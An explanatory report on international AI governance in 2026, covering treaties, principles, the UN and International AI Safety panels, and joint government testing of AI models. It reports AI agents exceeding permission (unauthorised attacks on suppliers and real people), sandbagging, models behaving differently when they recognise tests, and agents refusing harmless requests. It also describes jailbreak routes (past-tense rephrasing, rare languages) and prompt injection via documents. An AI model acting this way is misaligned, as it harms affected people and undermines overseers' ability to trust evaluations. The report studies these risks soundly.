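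The Council of Europe convention is not in force, because only the EU had ratified it by late October 2026. It needs four more ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. It will take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts when the last required ratification arrives. If that happened in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

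The signatories are 15 Council of Europe members, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Any country can join, but so far no country that stayed out of the negotiations has signed. The Advisory Body had warned that opening an agreement to outsiders might not broaden participation quickly enough to keep up with AI.

The exemptions for companies and security probably made it easier for countries such as the United States to sign. With these exemptions, even full ratification would add few duties for the companies that build frontier models. The convention may be most useful for protecting people from a state's own use of AI, for example in courts, policing and welfare.

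### The OECD and UNESCO principles

The two most widely used sets of principles overlap considerably. The OECD's, adopted in May 2019 and updated in May 2024, ask for AI that:

- benefits people and the planet
- respects human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- is transparent and explainable
- is robust, secure and safe
- has someone accountable for it

UNESCO's recommendation of November 2021 includes all of these in some form, but it is much longer and sometimes more specific. It opposes using AI for mass surveillance and for social scoring, which means rating citizens on their general behaviour. It also states that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and it has chapters on gender, culture and the environment. The OECD text is more practical about controlling individual systems. Since its 2024 update, it has called for ways to override,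 repair or safely switch off a system that risks causing undue harm.

A health ministry buying a diagnostic tool could use either the OECD or the UNESCO text to decide what to ask the seller, though neither would give it a right to an answer. Using the OECD text, it would ask how the tool fails and who is responsible. The UNESCO text would add questions about whether the tool works equally well for women and for speakers of minority languages.

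UNESCO and the OECD differ more in their membership. Almost every country supports UNESCO's text, but the United States was not a member when UNESCO adopted it. China is not an OECD member, although it accepted closely related principles through the G20. To join the Global Partnership on AI, now part of the OECD's work, a country must adhere to the OECD principles, show an active role in responsible AI and pay €20,000 a year, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The fee is small for most governments, and finding qualified staff to attend the meetings is probably harder.

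### Capacity

A government can sign a declaration without being able to test a model. The UN's scientific panel divides capacity into skilled people, a public service able to understand and regulate AI, and infrastructure such as computing power. It reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up.

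Weak capacity can lead directly to physical harm. The United Nations panel cites translations into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. One system turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", and another error turned smallpox into syphilis. To catch such mistakes, a health service needs Tigrinya speakers who have medical knowledge, access to the system and time to test it. The panel also reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data.

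Researchers have measured computing power better than other parts of capacity, though still roughly. The panel's figures of 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Its dataset covers about 500 systems found through company announcements, existing lists and web searches, and includes only machines with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time.

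The data from Pilz and colleagues stop in early 2025 and cover an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They think the shares are broadly representative, but Chinese machines may be harder to find. If the dataset covered Chinese capacity only half as well as other countries', the true shares would be about 65% for the United States and 26% for China. The two countries together would still have about 91%, so the finding that they hold most of the capacity is much more reliable than the size of the gap between them. More current numbers may follow, since the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs Summary Statement 2026* (2026) lists live data on computing capacity among its planned work.

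A machine's location also does not show who uses it. A company in Nairobi can rent computing power in Virginia, although it may lose access if American policy changes. The number of notable models a country produces is not proportional to its computing power either. The panel reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. China therefore produced more than half as many as the United States with perhaps a fifth of the computing power.

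Money is unlikely to close the gap in computing power. The Advisory Body estimated that a global fund for AI capacity would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated equipment and services. The hardware of xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, cost about $7 billion, so even at $1 billion a year the fund would need about seven years to buy one such machine. The Advisory Body wanted the fund to pay for shared resources, training, data and testing tools, not to guarantee access to advanced computing. The sum could make a real difference in these areas. For example, a few million dollars might pay for medical testing in several African languages.

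A country can also use an open-weight model, which it can adapt to local needs while keeping sensitive data within its borders. But it cannot rely on the developer to stop misuse, so it needs more expertise of its own to use the model safely.

### What governments asked for

IT-Online reports that in the UN consultation before the Geneva session, capacity-building came first only among governments, while safety came first among most other groups. These rankings may exaggerate the disagreement. The form that the OECD (2026) filled in asked respondents to select up to four of seven themes, without ranking them. If other respondents had the same form, the rankings reflect how many chose each theme. For example, if 80 of 100 governments chose capacity-building and 78 chose safety, capacity-building would come first even though most governments chose both.

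The respondents were self-selected, so the results are not a poll of world opinion. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society was the largest group. This mix is a useful correction to forums where Western governments dominate.

The governments' answer has two plausible explanations. Capacity-building brings money and technology, so governments have a reason to ask for it whatever they think about risk. But a ministry that cannot test a model may also see capacity as the first step towards safety. The Tigrinya errors fit the second explanation, because in that case building capacity and preventing harm are the same task. The two goals compete more when money goes to data centres but not to testers.

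### Does membership protect anyone?

Belonging to none of the seven sampled initiatives is weak evidence that people in the 118 countries lack protection from AI risks, though the figure is often used to suggest this. The United States belonged to all seven, yet it has no federal law placing a general safety duty on frontier developers, and its citizens get more protection from California's statute than from any of the initiatives. Safeguards built for the European market may protect people in a non-member country, as may that country's own consumer and medical law.

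A proper test of membership's effect would compare harms, or at least safeguards, in member and non-member countries with similar wealth and AI use. The counts don't provide that comparison. The UN panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument and concluded that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Richer countries are more likely to join these groups and to have capable regulators, so even a clear difference in harm might have little to do with membership.

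A more basic objection is that which countries take part matters more than how many. The United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable models in the panel's 2025 count. An agreement between the two on how to test models before release would cover most frontier development, while one signed by 100 countries without a frontier developer would cover almost none of it.

This argument is strong for rules on training and release, but it needs two qualifications. First, a few other places control essential supplies. The Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC each have at least 80% of the world market for a step in making advanced chips, and Taiwan is not a UN member, so it appears in none of the counts above. Second, the number of countries that matter will probably grow. The Advisory Body observed that the most advanced systems keep getting more expensive, while the cost of any given level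 of capability falls. In a few years, many more countries may be able to produce a dangerous capability that only two can produce today.

Getting the right countries to join an agreement is also not enough. The United States and China both accepted the G20 principles and signed the Bletchley Declaration, but neither text obliges them to do anything.

Wide membership matters most for harms that appear where people use AI. If scammers start using a cloned voice to empty mobile-money accounts in Tanzania, the Tanzanian police and phone companies will probably notice first. Members of an incident-sharing system that left them out would learn of the scam late, perhaps after it had spread to Kenya and Uganda. Wider membership could therefore improve safety directly, provided the new members have the staff to investigate such harms and somebody to report them to.

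Another argument for inclusion, which the Advisory Body made alongside its practical one, is that people in the 118 countries use these systems and bear some of the risks, so they have a claim to a say in the rules. This argument does not depend on results, so evidence that a two-country agreement worked better would not refute it.

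## What the scientific assessments found

Countries that disagree about rules can still work from the same evidence. The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, and the UN scientific panel, whose preliminary report followed in July, both review AI research for governments. They summarise other people's studies and don't test models themselves, so their reports have the same gaps as the research. The UN panel acknowledges that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich countries and English-language settings.

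### Who writes and reviews the reports

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Created by | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, August 2025 |
| Task | Summarise research on general-purpose AI and its emerging risks | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year |
| Authors | Over 30 writers under a chair, Yoshua Bengio | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
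| Reviewers | Specialists, government nominees, senior researchers, companies, civil society | None named in the preliminary report |
| Final say | Chair and writers | Panel members |
| May not | Recommend specific policies | Prescribe policy or cover military AI |
| Support staff | UK AI Security Institute; Mila, a Quebec research institute | UN technology office, with other UN agencies |
| Evidence runs to | November 2025 | May 2026 |

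Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sent early drafts of their report to subject specialists. A full draft then went to an advisory panel of government nominees, and to senior researchers, civil society organisations and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept, so no government or company could veto a sentence. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of the advisory panel. The 29 include China but not the United States, although researchers at American universities wrote parts of the report.

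More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered the UN's open call for experts, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. No country may have more than two members, and the United States, China and Germany each have two. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, told reporters that the members wrote the report in about six weeks, according to the United Nations transcript of the launch. The panel lists one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and mentions no outside review. It plans wider consultation before its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) has announced for 2027.

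The two bodies overlap. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two more UN panel members were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report for several of its main points about managing risk. Agreement between the two is therefore somewhat weaker evidence for governments than agreement between independent bodies would be.

At the launch of the UN report, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that policy recommendations would politicise the work and damage the panel's ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that staying out of policy made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Guterres was less cautious at the same event and drew his own conclusion, which the panel had not drawn: "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN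 News, 2026).

However, the panel does not always avoid recommending policy. On chatbots that flatter or manipulate users, it writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which most readers would take as a recommendation.

### What they found about managing risk

Both bodies conclude that tests before release are a poor guide to how a model will behave afterwards. In one experiment cited by Bengio and colleagues, researchers retrained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models.

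Tests fail for several other reasons. A model may have seen the answers during training, or it may use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions. In experiments, some models have also scored below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. AI agents are even harder to test because what they do depends on the tools and permissions they have. The United Nations panel therefore wants testers to examine the whole system in use, including its tools and users. Such tests cost much more than multiple-choice tests, and few organisations have paid for them.

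Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and surround the models with filters. These safeguards have made attacks harder, but users can still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. In one study, rephrasing the request in the past tense was enough. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to show that a system meets a numerical standard of reliability, and nobody can yet do this for a general-purpose model.

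Developers layer several imperfect safeguards. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through. But safeguards often share a weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers can sometimes get past them by writing in a language that is rare in the training data. An attacker who does so might defeat all three at once, in which case the layers add much less protection than they would if they failed independently.

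The UN panel warns that having a human review an AI system's work, even at every step, does not automatically improve results. It wants reviewers to concentrate on uncertain or ethically difficult decisions and on work that automatic checks cannot verify. It also cites a study in which attackers hid instructions in documents that AI coding agents read. Up to 84% of the attempts got the agents to run malicious commands.

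The third finding concerns secrecy. According to the UN panel, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, whereas independent assessors check medicines and aircraft. Developers also decide what level of risk is too high for release. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have stronger models in-house than the ones outsiders can study, and usually reveal little about their training data. Removing certain texts before training can keep a model from learning about biological threats, but outsiders cannot check whether a company did so without access to the data.

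Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, including protecting security and trade secrets. Outside scientists can't build a comparable model to study instead, because that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The situation has improved a little since both reports came out, because the EU's AI Office can now use its powers to inspect models, although what it learns will mostly stay confidential.

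The evidence for these three findings is uneven. Many separate experiments support the finding about tests. The finding about safeguards rests more on a lack of measurement, so the safeguards might work better or worse in practice than either body can show.

On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues judge that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control, though they are improving in relevant areas. The UN panel, with six more months of evidence, stresses that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Both statements can be true, but a minister who read only the first might be much less concerned than one who read only the second.

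### The evidence dilemma

Both bodies describe the evidence dilemma as a choice between acting early on weak evidence and acting late on strong evidence. Acting early has drawbacks. For example, the EU and California set thresholds for training computation, but developers can now also improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer a question. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may weaken such thresholds, because a model could fall below them and still be among the most capable.

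Waiting can do more damage when the harm is permanent. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, whereas a parliament can repeal a bad law, even if it takes years. Suppose a check before release costs $50 million in fees and delay, and could prevent a disaster costing $10 billion. The check is worth its price if it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing the disaster. A government would only need to know whether the probability is above 0.5%, not its exact value.

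The UN panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about some risks, including AI-assisted biological attacks by non-state groups. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

The case for waiting for more evidence is much weaker for harms that people can already see. The UN panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The exact number is uncertain, but the harm is clearly happening, so a government that still has no rule against such images cannot plausibly blame a lack of evidence.

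The argument also leaves out measures that produce evidence. A duty to report serious incidents, or to give independent testers access to a model, is useful even if the danger later proves small, and is easier to reverse than a ban. The UN panel itself calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and points to better tests, monitoring after release and incident databases.

These measures have limits. Reports of common failures, such as a chatbot giving wrong doses, accumulate quickly, but a rare catastrophe may come with little warning. A badly drafted reporting duty could also leave a regulator with many trivial cases. Even so, uncertainty about a severe risk is a better reason to start collecting evidence than to postpone every measure.

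There may also be a political bias towards waiting. A premature rule burdens a few companies that can complain immediately, while a late one may harm people who do not yet know they are at risk, many of them in countries with no influence over the developer.

### How quickly the findings age

Some of the figures in these reports were out of date within months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In July, the UN panel put the number at over a billion. The capabilities of AI agents are changing even faster than the number of users.

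The UN panel's estimate that the length of software tasks agents can complete doubles every four to seven months comes from research by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures how long skilled people take to do various tasks, most of them in software. It then works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. A chart in the panel's report gives a doubling time of 6.6 months for the longer trend and 4.6 months since October 2024, so the slow end of the panel's range was already out of date in July.

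In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The difference from four months sounds small, but it compounds:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth over the panel's three-year term |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (panel, slow end) | 3.3 times | 35 times |
| 4 months (panel, fast end) | 8 times | 512 times |
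| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 10 times | 1,024 times |

The last column shows what the rates would imply if they held for three years, which is not certain. METR put the best time horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours in November 2026, a doubling every 4.2 months, which is within the panel's range. Progress may have sped up recently, but METR also used new and harder tasks for the later figure, so the change of tests could explain part of the difference.

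A model with a time horizon of 27 hours still fails half the tasks of that length, and the tasks have answers that are easy to check, unlike much office work, so the figure does not mean that a company can leave an agent alone for a day. The Safety Report stated that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because "reliably" is a stricter standard than half the time, but a regulator who planned around the Safety Report's figure would have been badly unprepared by November.

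The UN panel can publish thematic briefs between its annual reports and has since issued one on AI agents. These briefs are quicker to produce but get less scientific scrutiny.

### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

The panel's findings will help only if governments with opposed interests trust them. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written for the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke argues that too much government involvement would damage the panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation could make its findings irrelevant to policy.

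Oweke previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He reports that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators settled on a vague resolution that does not explain how the panel should make its rules, so the panel has to write them itself.

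The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) handles the same tension through detailed procedures. Governments help define its questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists assess the evidence and write the reports, and a plenary of all member states sets the rules. A government that has approved a sentence will find it harder to dismiss later. But each cycle takes six to seven years. On that schedule, an assessment that began when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would arrive in late 2028 at the earliest.

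Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which a separate advisory council would review the annual report and could add footnotes. This might let governments comment on the report without being able to change its scientific findings.

The sharpest criticism came a week after the preliminary report, when Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown how it protects itself from governments or industry. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations of its members' interests. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology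 company. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of improper influence. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

The panel had already answered some of these points. Before the report came out, the United Nations explained that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and that the panel's findings need no UN review or approval. In principle, this rules out the line-by-line editing that IPCC reports go through. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government. But their disclosures stay private, so outsiders cannot check them. The IPCC also keeps its experts' declarations confidential, but it has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its members' declarations, as the European Medicines Agency does.

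They also object that the report plays down disagreement, although the panel's mandate is to document it. Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", but its disclaimer says that no member is expected to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which findings all 40 members accepted and which a few disputed. A list of seven evidence gaps at the end helps, but a gap in the evidence is different from a disagreement about what the evidence means.

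Another objection, which is partly fair, is that the panel criticises companies for assessing their own models but relies on evidence from companies and groups close to them. The section on cyberattacks draws on Anthropic's announcements about its Mythos model, though it also cites Mozilla, which used the model to find flaws in its Firefox browser. The objection is weaker for the doubling estimate, because METR does not develop the models it tests.

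The report has whole chapters on human rights, on the economy, and on culture and children, so Tucker and colleagues are least convincing when they write that it covers existing harms much more thinly than catastrophic risk. They are right, however, that the panel never explains how it chose and ranked its topics.

The panel's support staff are also a concern. According to Oweke, governments did not want to hand the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy interests. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN agencies. The panel says that those who help with drafting answer to its members on content. Yet its report describes a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option". The members may well have reached that view unaided, but outsiders cannot confirm this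 without published records of their discussions.

The panel could fix much of this itself before its next annual report by publishing its methods and meeting summaries and stating how confident it is in each finding. Tucker and colleagues also propose two changes that depend on governments and the UN Secretariat. One is a conflict-of-interest system with published declarations. The other is pooled funding, with a clear separation between the scientists and the UN office that supports them.

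## What joint testing by governments has shown

The scientific assessments do not test models, but some governments do, and since 2024 they have run several joint tests. The main aim was to improve testing methods, so the results show more about how hard AI is to measure than about which models are safe.

### The network and its new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024 with the same ten members it has now. In its mission statement, it set out to "drive technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance".

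In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already renamed their own institutes that year. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the federal standards institute. NIST (2026) promised that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The US government probably finds a technical remit easier to accept than a shared safety policy.

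The new name suits the joint exercises, which were about measurement from the start, but a focus on measurement can narrow the work. NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026), the network's first guidance document, covers automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents and measurements of how a model tends to behave. The members plan to work on agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates the network.

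*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's website, counts 11 jurisdictions with AI safety institutes or similar bodies. India is one of them but is outside the network, as is China. The members' resources vary. Canada's institute has CA$50 million over five years, according to the encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. Britain's had studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years of opening.

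### The joint exercises

| Exercise | Institutes | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, pilot | Led by the US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers, use of several languages |
| February 2025, conversation | Nine | Two open-weight models | More than 6,000 translated prompts, ten languages |
| July 2025, data leaks and fraud by agents | Nine | One large closed model, one smaller open-weight model | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
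| July 2025, hacking by agents | UK, EU and Australia ran the tests; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them | Two open-weight models | 119 hacking puzzles |

The pilot mainly showed that small differences in method could change a model's score. For the next exercise, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a group that checked whether models followed safety rules in different languages, as the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes. Every member except the United States took part in both 2025 exercises, though the American centre supplied some of the software for the hacking tests.

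*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the tests on agents. The institutes gave each agent simulated tools and put it in one of three situations. Some requests were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hostile instruction. The rest were harmless but carried a hidden risk. For example, a user asked the agent to post the tweets in a file, one of which contained a password. People fluent in each language then read a record of the agent's actions and marked it pass or fail.

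The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages, and the smaller one averaged 23%. In the February exercise, the best results for conversation had reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so Seah and colleagues treat the drop only as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe.

A pass rate of 46% reflects both safety and reliability, because an agent failed if it did harm, refused a harmless request or could not use its tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in such execution failures. The agent therefore did not necessarily do harm in the other 54% of cases.

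The Canadian team found a more worrying version of this problem in Farsi. Hostile instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English when the user's own request was harmless. The team thinks the models were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and expects them to become less safe in that language as they become more capable.

Two other AI models graded the agents' work. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually too lenient. In one case, they classed a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. They disagreed with the human graders most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a government that used AI graders instead of people to save money would get its least reliable results in those languages.

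In the hacking tests, the institutes changed one setting at a time to see what affected the score. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made little difference, while the choice of puzzle set mattered most. A higher "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's scores but hardly affected the other's. The report's closing summary mixes up the two models.

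The testers also found signs of software faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Anyone who saw only the final scores would have thought the models failed because they lacked ability.

Singapore and South Korea have since run a smaller test of whether AI agents leak data. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* explains that the test followed from the finding that agents struggled with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The two institutes used more realistic tasks, in settings such as customer service and office work.

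### Why two institutes can score the same model differently

Suppose the Kenyan and Japanese institutes both test whether an agent will publish a password contained in a file of tweets. They use the same model, but each institute makes its own choices at every step of the test.

Testers begin by translating the task and the tools. If a translator changes the file's name in the request but not in the tool that opens it, the agent gets an error and never reads the password. Testers then write the instructions, or prompt. A model may respond well to one wording and badly to another, so testers have to try several to measure its best performance. NAAIMES advises them to do this on separate practice tasks, because otherwise they may tune the prompt to the tasks whose results they will report.

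Next, each institute has to run the model. One company may host it in a compressed form that makes more mistakes, while another hosts the full version. The institutes also choose the temperature, how much computing the agent may use and whether its safeguards are on. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can vary because of how the host groups requests. In one puzzle set from the hacking tests, each model solved about half of the puzzles only some of the time with the same settings.

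The effect of a test setting can also change as models improve. In the 2025 tests, doubling the agents' computing budget produced almost no extra successes. But in July 2026 AISI reported that raising such limits changed both the measured ability of agents and how fast progress appeared.

Finally, testers have to decide what counts as a pass. Suppose the agent notices the password, starts posting and then stops to ask the user what to do. One grader may pass it for asking, while another may fail it for starting. The score also depends on how attempts are counted. A model that solves a puzzle on 30% of single attempts has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten, so either figure could accurately be reported as its score.

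### When a difference is real

Suppose the Kenyan institute gives the model 60% and the Japanese institute gives it 68%, each on 100 different tasks. The gap is 8 points. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 100) ≈ 0.068, or about 7 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from −5 to +21 points. This range includes zero, so the results don't establish a real difference, but they are also consistent with a gap of 15 points.

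The institutes could learn more if both used the same 100 tasks. Suppose their results agree on 88 tasks. Of the other 12, the model passed ten only in Japan and two only in Kenya. The gap is still 8 points, but if chance alone decided each of the 12, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The institutes would then have good reason to look for a difference in their methods. Detecting the same difference with separate sets of tasks would take far more data, which is one of the best arguments for joint testing.

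In the agent tests, the larger model passed 57% of the tasks in English and the smaller one 24%. By the same arithmetic, this gap is more than six standard errors, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. The larger model scored about 10 points higher in English than in Farsi, with a standard error of nearly 6 if the two sets of results are treated as independent. That is at most weak evidence of a real difference, particularly as the institutes ran each model only once per language.

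Press reports often rank models based on smaller gaps. Digital Today reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest hacking tasks, "higher than Mythos' 68.6 percent". A tester would need about 2,000 independent tasks for each model to show that this 2.8-point gap was more than chance.

### Access depends on the developer

Anyone can test an open-weight model, but government testers usually need the developer's consent to examine a closed model before its release. The American centre made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the early access that developers may offer under Executive Order 14409 will be used for this testing.

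British practice is also voluntary. AISI has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and works with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 the two institutes assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

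A developer that can refuse access can also set conditions, such as how long the testers get and whether they may switch off the safeguards. The testers also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, so they might be cautious about publishing bad news. AISI's record is somewhat reassuring, since it reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

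With a legal right of access, such as the EU's AI Office has, governments would not depend on companies' consent. However, companies might then share only what the law requires, while voluntary partners sometimes offer engineers' time and unreleased versions of their models. Governments probably need both legal access and voluntary cooperation.

### What one well-resourced institute can learn

AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls, to test whether a model could break in without human help when nobody had deliberately left a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had succeeded in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

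Progress had been rapid. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against the much harder Zero Energy in all 12 runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time.

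AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. The network also had no security staff to notice an attack, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The larger expenses were building a realistic network, hiring people who could interpret the results and getting access to the models without their cyber safeguards. Most states have no such network, staff or access. A regulator in Ghana can read AISI's findings, but cannot use them to judge how a hospital network in Accra would fare, or whether the public version's safeguards hold against requests in Twi. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre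 has urged organisations to reassess their resilience. Ghana could follow the same advice, but it would have to rely on British testing.

It may be better for a few institutes, rather than every country, to run the most dangerous tests and share the results, while others test ordinary reliability in their own languages. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI in 2026, for example, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Wider access to models without safeguards would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

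Canada's institute argues that testers should publish their aims and methods but withhold details that would help an attacker. France's institute advises testers with little money to first identify which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. In May 2026, Britain agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute. Countries outside such agreements still depend on what the institutes choose to publish.

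### Standards and rival efforts to set them

A technical standard could make tests more comparable by giving everyone who follows it the same definitions or procedures. The best-known international standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. A certificate under it shows that a company has procedures for finding and handling risks, but not how often its model gets a drug dose wrong.

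The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. Once the European Commission formally accepts a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. This makes the technical committees unusually influential, and their delays helped postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

For the most advanced models, the EU's code of practice already requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results apply outside the test. The network's non-binding guidance helps with both. It recommends that testers record the model version, host, prompts and settings, and keep full logs. If the Kenyan and Japanese institutes had kept such records, they could tell whether a translation or a grader caused the gap between their scores.

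NIST is trying to speed up formal standards with its "Zero Draft" project. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recommends building on such work. Its five steps are to:

- balance common methods with adaptation to languages and cultures
- test throughout a system's life
- train qualified examiners and explain results to different audiences
- fit tests to each organisation's role, since a developer and a company using its model face different problems
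- involve people from around the world in designing the tests

The roadmap reflects its authors' views, not official OECD policy. It is sensible, but it does not settle who would pay for the examiners or who would make developers admit them. The joint exercises also show that its first step is harder than it sounds, because adapting a test to Telugu, for example, can change what it measures.

China is promoting its own effort. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems at a UN-backed summit in Geneva in July 2026. The initiative invites organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity, Tanner and colleagues report. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, held a workshop on its own benchmarking work at the same summit.

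The Chinese initiative could help countries that the institutes' network leaves out. It could also produce a second set of benchmarks, so that a model might pass in Shanghai and fail in London without anyone knowing why. To help avoid this, both groups could run a few identical, harmless tasks on the same open-weight model and compare their logs. They would learn how far their methods differ without having to reveal secrets.

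### From the test to everyday use

Even if two institutes agreed perfectly, both could be wrong about how a model will behave in use, because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Agents in the 2025 exercise sometimes recognised that they were in a simulation. One filled in an official application with a false identity and added that people should use such simulations "responsibly and ethically". The record does not show whether the agent would have refused in a real office. NAAIMES warns that a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers cannot yet measure this well.

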